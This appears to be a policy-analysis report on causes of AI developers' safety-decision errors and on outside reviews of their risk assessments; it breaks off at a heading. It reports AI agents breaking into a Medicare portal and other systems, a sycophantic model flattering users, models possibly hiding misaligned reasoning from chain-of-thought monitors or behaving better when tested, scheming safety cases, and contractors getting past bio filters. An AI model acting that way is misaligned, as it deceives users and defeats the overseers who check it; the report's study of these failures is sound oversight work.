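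Those final counts do include the effect of any carelessness, though. So if the older trial's figures are right, double-checking reduced errors by 29% overall, even if it made the first nurse less careful.

The overlap rate, *d*, also determines how careless the first judge can become before a veto stops helping. A veto multiplies the number of false approvals by *d*, so it stops helping only if the first judge's false approvals rise by a factor of 1/*d*. With a *d* of 20%, the first judge would have to become five times as likely to approve an unsafe plan, while with a *d* of 71%, an increase of about 40% would be enough. Carelessness is therefore most dangerous when the second check is weak but everyone believes it is strong. This calculation may be too pessimistic, since slips from inattention are probably easier for a reviewer to catch than other mistakes.

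Expecting a check can also make people more careful. The factories in Gujarat reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive honest reports. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of laboratory experiments by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, concluded that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to justify a judgement to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them, and if they learn about the audience only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have already decided.

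A developer should therefore tell its staff about an outside review before they start work on a safety case, and choose reviewers whose verdicts are hard to predict. Staff who know that a reviewer cares mainly about one set of tests will probably prepare those tests well and neglect the rest.

Whether people become more or less careful probably also depends on what happens when the checker finds a mistake. A factory that exceeded the limits by a wide margin could face heavy penalties. Two nurses who sign for a dose share the blame for an error, and there may be no blame if the second nurse catches it in time. A developer can hold its staff responsible for the errors they send to a reviewer by recording the staff's conclusions before the review and comparing them with the reviewer's findings.

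Gujarat's random re-checks suggest a way to check AI developers' smaller safety decisions, which are too numerous for an outside reviewer to read them all. Auditors knew that engineers would repeat one in five of their readings, but not which ones. A developer could similarly send a random fifth of its smaller safety decisions to an outside reviewer, and tell staff which ones only after they had decided. Staff could not rely on the reviewer to catch any particular mistake, but they would have to be ready to defend every decision.

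## What caused AI developers' known mistakes in safety decisions?

A safety decision can go wrong for four main reasons. The people who decide may lack information they need, or misread what they have. Commercial pressure may push them towards the decision that suits the company. Or they may decide well, but the company fails to carry out the decision. Better judgement and outside review each work well against some of these causes and poorly against others.

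### Four causes and their remedies

| Cause of the error | How to improve the first judge | What a second judge would need |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Design better tests; ask what the existing ones leave out | Evidence of their own |
| Misread information | Train staff to weigh evidence | Different assumptions |
| Commercial pressure | Change the incentives, or set a rule in advance | No stake in the answer, and power to act on it |
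| Failure to carry out a decision | Nothing to improve, since the decision was right | Access to the working system as well as the documents |

Training in reasoning helps most when developers misread the information they have. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Training can also help when information is missing, because people who reason carefully ask what the tests could not have shown. But some information does not exist before release. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that new capabilities may emerge unexpectedly once a model is in use, so audits before release may not prevent every incident.

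Reasoning skill does little to counter commercial pressure, because a skilled reasoner who wants to launch can use that skill to find faults in the evidence against launching. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, even though their skills had not.

Skill in making decisions also does little when a company fails to carry them out. Executives may correctly decide that a model needs a filter, but somebody still has to switch it on and test it where it is supposed to run.

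Most mistakes have more than one cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adopts the idea from human-factors research that an incident results from a chain of causes, running from an organisation's practices down to one person's error. Asking which changes would have altered the outcome is therefore more useful than looking for a single cause.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company saw the problem within two days and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

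OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched an update to its model. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

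OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it also misread the evidence it had. People tend to like flattery, so the update would probably have done well in the A/B test even if it was only more flattering. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can also reward flattery, and it believes this helped cause the problem. Because the A/B tests used the same ratings, they were likely to miss a fault that the ratings had encouraged.

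Better judgement would probably have changed this decision, because the developer already had its testers' warning. Someone who asked whether a bad update could have produced the same A/B result would have given that result less weight and the testers more. If one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, their unease raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to 31%. A good A/B result hardly lowers that chance, because a flattering model can also pass the test. The remaining risk seems high enough to justify a few more days of testing.

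Those figures are invented, however. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but in its account it does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If they had doubts about every update, ignoring those doubts was more reasonable than it now looks.

The case for an outside reviewer is weaker. A reviewer who saw only the test scores would probably have approved the update too. One who talked to the model for several days might have felt uneasy, but OpenAI already had testers who felt that way and lacked the power to stop the launch. OpenAI would also have been unlikely to ask an outsider, because it used external testers for its most capable models and for risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

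OpenAI changed its process in ways that address both causes. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. This brings testers closer to having a veto, though the company still decides which of their concerns should block a launch. The sycophancy tests are a narrower fix, because the next unexpected fault will probably be a different one.

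OpenAI did not mention commercial pressure in its explanation. Such pressure may have played no part, but an update that users like is also good for business, and a company has little reason to volunteer that business interests influenced a launch.

### Eleven months without a filter

In May 2025, Anthropic began to deploy models with classifiers, separate AI filters that block help with biological weapons. The decision was sound, but the company only partly carried it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in its August risk report. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the company's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

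A software flag meant only for internal use caused the failure. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so the records that would have revealed the failure were never made. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything that people had typed during those months. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get round the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but this check could not show how many harmful conversations Claude had missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk,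 partly because most of the conversations were short.

Better judgement in May 2025 would not have helped, because the executives had chosen the right safeguard. It might have helped in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first risk report while the gap was still open. The authors had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and they rated the risk as very low. The company has since changed that rating to low. The failure to carry out the first decision had left the authors without information they needed for the second. They could have found the gap by asking for a list of every route to the models and proof that the filters worked on each. Sending a harmless message designed to trigger the filter would have been enough to test each route.

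An outside reviewer who only read the February report would probably have missed the gap, because the report left out the platforms where it occurred. METR reviewed only that report's section on automated research. To find the gap, a reviewer of the biology section would have needed permission to test the safeguards directly. The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic noticed the gap, so the case provides no direct evidence that better judgement or independent checks would have revealed it sooner.

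Similar failures give some indirect evidence. In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work and without the biology filters, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. At OpenAI, a configuration error during a move to new software in November 2025 caused some of its customers' audit logs to disappear. According to OpenAI (2026), an unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and the company learned of the missing logs only when customers complained the following February. In both cases, the problem was noticed by people outside the company who had seen the system in use, not by reviewers reading a safety argument.

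Insiders sometimes find such failures too, but it can take a long time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that misconfigured filters had let unwanted material into its training data for several generations of models. Staff discovered this while investigating a recent model's behaviour. For this kind of error, frequent tests of safeguards in use seem more promising than executives with better judgement or another reader of the risk report. A developer's own staff can run most of these tests.

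### The late warning to Australia

An OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. Better judgement and outside review could both have affected OpenAI's decision about when to tell the government, although that decision was not about releasing a model.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents that the Australian government released in November. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The delay was 83 days, but OpenAI did not know what had happened for up to 54 of them, so only the last 29 or more reflect a decision about disclosure.

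OpenAI then handled the notification badly. It reported a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. The message explained that an OpenAI model had exploited the flaw, but it resembled a routine report about a weakness in someone else's software. OpenAI's policy for such reports does not commit to strict publication timelines. If OpenAI's staff treated the break-in that way, they may have felt little urgency.

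OpenAI's own explanation suggests that staff misjudged how much they needed to know before informing others. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

A wish to avoid bad publicity could also explain the delay. There is no direct evidence of this in the Medicare case, but there is some from an earlier case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed employees had told Reuters that executives pressed them to keep quiet about it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but the employees' claim was about executives. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company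 said it had regarded the wiki incident as misalignment, similar to cases it had already made public. It had treated its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face as a security breach, and disclosed that the next day.

OpenAI therefore already knew how to disclose a breach quickly. Better judgement would probably have shortened the 29 days if staff were waiting for a fuller picture, but it would have made little difference if they were reluctant to disclose. A fixed deadline would help in either case, because it leaves staff less to decide. OpenAI told the hearing that it now notifies affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting laws. One weakness of its own rule is that the company still decides what counts as a breach, and the wiki case shows how much can depend on that decision.

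An outside reviewer could have helped only with access to OpenAI's internal records in August. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, could do little without them. On 10 August he asked OpenAI about several security incidents that it had disclosed in July. The company replied on 31 August, when its security team had known about the Medicare incident for at least 19 days. In a second letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. Casar could hardly have asked about the Medicare incident, because he had never heard of it. A reviewer with access to the incident records and a duty to warn the people affected could have warned them up to about a month sooner, but this is a guess because no outsider had that role.

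Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government within days. Anthropic says it has not faced such a situation in Australia, so his statement is weak evidence that better judgement would have been enough.

### The mistakes that stay hidden

These cases are a biased sample. The public learned of the GPT-4o mistake because millions of people could see it, and of the classifier gap because Anthropic chose to publish it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the attack on Hugging Face had led it to search its old records. Likewise, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), Anthropic started reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and found incidents that had gone undetected since April. A developer that doesn't look for mistakes will have a cleaner public record than one that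 does. Anthropic concluded from the classifier gap that "other, similar issues unknown to us" had become more likely.

The sample probably also misrepresents how common each cause is. A misconfigured filter leaves traces in software that somebody can find a year later, and a company can admit to it without much shame. Commercial pressure may leave no trace beyond a conversation. The public cases therefore don't establish that failures to carry out decisions are common and commercial pressure is rare.

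False rejections are even harder to find. The biology filter on Claude Fable 5 is a partial exception. At launch it blocked many harmless requests, and the excess caution was easy to notice because users could see each refusal. Anthropic later retrained the filter to block far fewer harmless requests, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. Outsiders have no such evidence about models that stay inside a company. For example, Anthropic's August report described a model more capable than Mythos 5 that the company does not plan to release. According to thezvi, that model may be too specialised for general use, or too dangerous.

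## What have outside reviewers found that AI developers had missed?

Most of the mistakes in the last section were found after something had gone wrong. An outside review of a developer's risk assessment is meant to find weaknesses sooner. METR, which has the longest public record of such reviews, examined Anthropic's assessments five times between October 2025 and November 2026. In October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, it agreed with the company that the overall risk was low. It also found errors that Anthropic's staff had missed and arguments that were weaker than they looked.

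### A question about training

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own will contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already public, and rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work reviewing the report. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft, sample data from its alignment tests and a draft of an internal review. METR could question staff, and it asked the company to complete a checklist of assumptions the report's argument depended on.

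Several items on the checklist concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes there, the model may keep its bad intentions but learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

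METR uncovered this error by asking a question, not by finding it in the data. Anthropic's staff then found the answer in their own records. They could have looked it up at any time, but people who trained a model may take for granted an assumption that an outsider has to ask about.

METR's main objection concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It argued that a model might be able to pursue a misaligned goal without writing anything down, or might recognise a test without reasoning about it and behave well because it was being tested. Either possibility would weaken the alignment tests, and much of the argument relied on these tests. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited, so the objection only slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion.

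An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR calls an issue significant if it makes a claim meaningfully uncertain without affecting the main conclusion. Some of the final 12 issues were new, so at least 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared. That is a good result for ten weeks of discussion, but it measures improvements to the report. Defining a term more clearly can remove an issue without making the model any less risky.

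METR also tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had managed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

### The internal review of the same report

Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the report and, like METR, saw evidence that the public did not. Both groups endorsed Anthropic's estimate of the risk but doubted parts of the evidence and argument. Anthropic's authors largely agreed with the two reviews, though not with every objection.

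The agreement between the reviewers is weaker confirmation than it looks, because METR received a draft of the internal review soon after it began and could no longer give a fully separate opinion. METR's clearest contribution of its own is the correction about training pressure, which followed from its request for details.

The project also led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of how sabotage might happen, and to change its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Anthropic attributed these changes both to drafting the report and to working with the two review teams, so it isn't possible to say how much METR contributed.

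With the same effort, a developer could also estimate how many issues its internal team and the outside team both missed, by keeping the teams apart until each had submitted a list. Suppose the internal team listed 20 issues and the outside team 15, with 10 on both lists. The outside team would have found half of the internal team's issues. If it also found half of all issues, there are 30 in total, of which the two teams found 25 and missed five. This estimate assumes that the teams find issues independently. If the same issues are easy for both to find, the true number missed is higher.

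### Opus 4.6 and the limits of alignment tests

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw passages that the public version left out, read a draft of another internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

METR's main doubt this time was whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test, and the tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected they had missed more. It recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognised tests and whether it disguised misaligned reasoning. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR published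 reviews of both versions.

### The survey of 16 staff

The next review dealt with a different danger, that a model could automate research and development (R&D) and so speed up dangerous technologies, including AI itself. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate such work. The model scored too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to still support that claim, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

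METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examines the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

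Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something else, and counted the missing answer as a no. In METR's more accurate description, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

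Following up only the worrying answers can turn random errors into bias. Suppose two of the five overstated their concern because they misread the question, and two of the other 11 understated theirs for the same reason. These errors would roughly cancel out, but talking only to the five corrects the overstatements and leaves the understatements in place, so the final count understates the staff's concern. METR rated this a minor issue because the summaries it saw gave no sign of strong pressure on the five.

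The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed the company's next level of safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's earlier trials with software developers had also made it sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

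Two further objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that a model that couldn't automate AI research couldn't automate weapons research, for example. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument for it. Anthropic had also asked only about full automation, but progress could still become dangerously fast if AI carried out every experiment while people chose the direction of research.

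METR agreed that the risk was very low but rejected the report's argument for that conclusion. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating research in a dangerous field. Anthropic had also sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and data on internal use, which helped but were not enough on their own.

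Much of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February. METR's agreement in May therefore supports the view that the release was safe, but it doesn't show that the company had good grounds for believing so at the time. A developer that reasons the same way about a more dangerous model may turn out to be wrong.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished reviews on 27 April. One review covered the report as it stood, and the other assumed the small changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was to disclose the missing answer and call the improvements to the model's tools "modest". These changes would remove one of five significant issues and one of four minor ones. METR also recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and let staff give any percentage, and that Anthropic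 report other kinds of evidence, such as how quickly its algorithms are becoming more efficient.

Someone trained in survey design could have found most of these faults by reading the questionnaire, without special knowledge of the model. In this case, better internal judgement could have caught much of what the reviewer found. But the report had also been through an internal review, and the miscounted answer was still in it when METR finished.

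### A quick test and a missed incident

METR's most detailed reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came after Anthropic had released the models. Its review of Claude Mythos 5 came before release but was much less detailed. In June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in earlier tests. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder tasks. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would need more time, tests and information. METR did not mention any change to Anthropic's plans.

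Two months later, preparing evidence for METR helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed, before METR had read any of that evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

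Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and found no other incident as serious. Staff had rechecked which records existed because they expected an outside reader. A developer could get some of this benefit by requiring its teams to prepare every file as if for an outsider, though the effect would probably fade if no outsider ever read the files.

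The fourth incident also weakens one of METR's earlier reasons for reassurance. In March, METR had drawn confidence from the lack of major incidents since Opus 4.6 became public, but neither it nor Anthropic knew then what an early version had done in January. A lack of known incidents is less reassuring when nobody has searched thoroughly for them. Knowing about this incident might not have changed METR's verdict, because it happened in testing and the model had been misinformed about where it was.

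### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. The company also rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before, because models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

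METR reviewed the two sections separately. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic's comments led them to clarify some wording and improve part of their method, but not to change any conclusion. Reviewers also make mistakes, and a developer that reads a draft can correct some of them.

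The review of automated R&D went much deeper. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

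The main issue was a threshold in Anthropic's policy that is meant to give early warning of runaway progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. The company's models must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

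In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

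METR published its own estimate alongside the review. The estimate relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into a single score.

| What is being estimated | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth in the benchmark score, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
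| The same growth under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same growth when other developers' models are included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff's own work, by their own estimate | About 12 |

These figures do not show conclusively whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Treating the main analysis's confidence interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. The interval also leaves out some uncertainty, such as which models to include. The evidence is too imprecise to support either "not yet by a factor of 2" or a flat statement that the company has passed two. METR also drew on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish, and METR's team was not unanimous.

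The second condition is about as uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the figures may not apply to more complex work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

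The staff's figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR gave it little weight. But it is consistent with overall progress being twice as fast. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so the search for better algorithms speeds up by less than their work does. On Cotra's simple assumption that researchers' labour and computing power matter equally, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to make algorithms improve three times as fast.

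METR told Anthropic in the spring that its argument overlooked acceleration short of full automation, and the dispute in November was about that kind of acceleration. METR's objection may have helped draw attention to it, although Anthropic was already monitoring its pace of progress in February.

METR found little that Anthropic had missed on the central number. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. People outside the company learned the most, because they had read "not yet by a factor of 2" and now knew that Anthropic had been less certain than that. An outside reviewer can therefore be useful even when the developer's staff know more, because the staff decide how much of their doubt to make public. The public still has to trust METR in this case, since *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic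 in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers found most informative.

### Reviewing Google DeepMind's argument from outside

A review with almost no access can still find serious weaknesses. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes a review of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

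DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

Barrett and colleagues focused much of their criticism on the first step. If a model can do severe harm without great stealth, a poor score on stealth tests doesn't make it safe. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from doing such harm inside a company. The reviewers found only a short paragraph of support for this, and offered two counterexamples in which nobody had to deceive anyone. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.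 In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two because it meets the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which they defined as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's update cost at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone, while Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion minimum. Both cases show that one change can get past ordinary controls and cause enormous damage before anyone reacts. Both were accidents, so neither shows that a deliberate saboteur would escape notice, but a misaligned model could try to make such a change look like a mistake.

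DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. The safety case also covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether this meant deployment to DeepMind's researchers or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. A model with access to those products would have far more opportunities to do damage. Barrett and colleagues also asked what would invalidate the safety case, since developers are working to give models some of the abilities that it assumes they lack.

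Some of these gaps may exist only in the published paper. DeepMind may have a list of internal users or a fuller analysis of hazards that it did not publish, and the reviewers could not tell whether these existed. METR, by contrast, learned about the training pressure and the unanswered survey question by asking Anthropic. The DeepMind reviewers' strongest objection relied on knowledge of how ordinary software had failed elsewhere and required no private information.

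### Rivals testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than Claude models did. OpenAI reported that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, up to 70% of the time in some tests. This reduced false answers but also made the models less useful.

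A rival has skilled staff and separately developed tests, so it may find faults that the first company's tests miss. It also has a commercial interest in the result. The exchange added new evidence about the models, but neither company reviewed the other's argument for releasing them.

### What the reviews changed

METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic is weak evidence about the overlap rate, *d*, because *d* covers only unsafe models. If the models were as safe as both believed, there were no false approvals to catch, and a poor reviewer would have agreed as often as a good one. METR's objections are better evidence of independence, because in them METR questioned tests and assumptions that Anthropic had accepted.

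Most of the reviews also came too late to affect the release of the models they covered, though they could still affect later decisions. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models 25 days after METR published its November findings, but the timing alone does not show that METR influenced the pause.

| Review | Wording | Evidence | Conclusion about risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
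| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025 | Not a review of a written argument | New test results | No joint verdict on risk | Models already released |
| METR on Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Anthropic revised parts of the report | Corrected account of training pressure | Unchanged | Models already released; later training changed, partly because of the reviews |
| METR on Opus 4.6 and sabotage, March 2026 | Anthropic sent a revised version | METR asked for more work on whether models recognise tests | Unchanged | Model already released |
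| Barrett and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2026 | Reviewers asked for clearer definitions | Counterexamples to a central assumption | Reviewers doubted that the case could support decisions | Unclear whether DeepMind had used the case in its release decision |
| METR on Opus 4.6 and automated R&D, May 2026 | METR expected two corrections | Anthropic gave METR more in private | Unchanged, but METR found the published case inadequate | Model already released |
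| METR's test of Mythos 5, June 2026 | Not a review of a written argument | Results on 38 tasks | Probably unable to automate long research projects | METR mentioned no change |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | Small edits to METR's own review | Based only on Anthropic's internal report | METR kept its own conclusions | Came two months after the risk report |
| METR on automated R&D, November 2026 | METR preferred "roughly two" to "less than two" | New estimate of the speed-up | Risk still low, but warning threshold plausibly crossed | Came more than three months after the date it assessed |

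## How independent are the outside reviewers, and what power do they have?

Anthropic gave METR's staff the access they needed to write the November review, then decided how much of the evidence the public could see. A review's value depends on terms like these and on the reviewer's skill. Five terms matter most: who chooses and pays the reviewer, what the reviewer may see, who controls publication, what ties the reviewer has to the company, and whether anyone has to act on a negative finding.

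### Choosing and paying the reviewer

Anthropic, rather than a regulator, chose METR and the two other evaluators it named in October 2026, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its conditions say that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, but the company decides who meets them. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to large businesses. Accenture is big enough that losing this work would hardly threaten it, but a bank's auditor would have to justify a similar business relationship with the bank.

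METR takes no cash from AI developers and is funded mainly by donations. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR would therefore lose no fee by reporting bad news, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who were paid by the factories they audited. But it could lose the access that developers give it, which donors cannot replace.

### What the reviewer may see

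Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review on a single document, Anthropic's internal risk report, while the team that studied automated research was inside the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes six METR staff with access comparable to an employee's, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company supplied their equipment and workspace. Companies can usually see what happens on their own computers, so an employee who wants to tell a reviewer something in confidence may prefer to do it elsewhere.

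Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests under this "employee-like" access, although the access exceeded what METR had expected. The right to decline matters less when reviewers can say what was refused, because the refusal is then evidence too. It matters more when reviewers don't know what to ask for, and an employee who was there when a test failed will always know more about what to ask for than an outside reviewer.

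A reviewer may also have access to a developer's documents but not its models, or the reverse. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought. In the autumn review at Anthropic, METR had far more records and interviews but did not use the unreleased models. A reviewer with only the records has to rely on the developer's tests, while one given only the model may never learn which worrying results the developer has already seen.

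### Who controls publication

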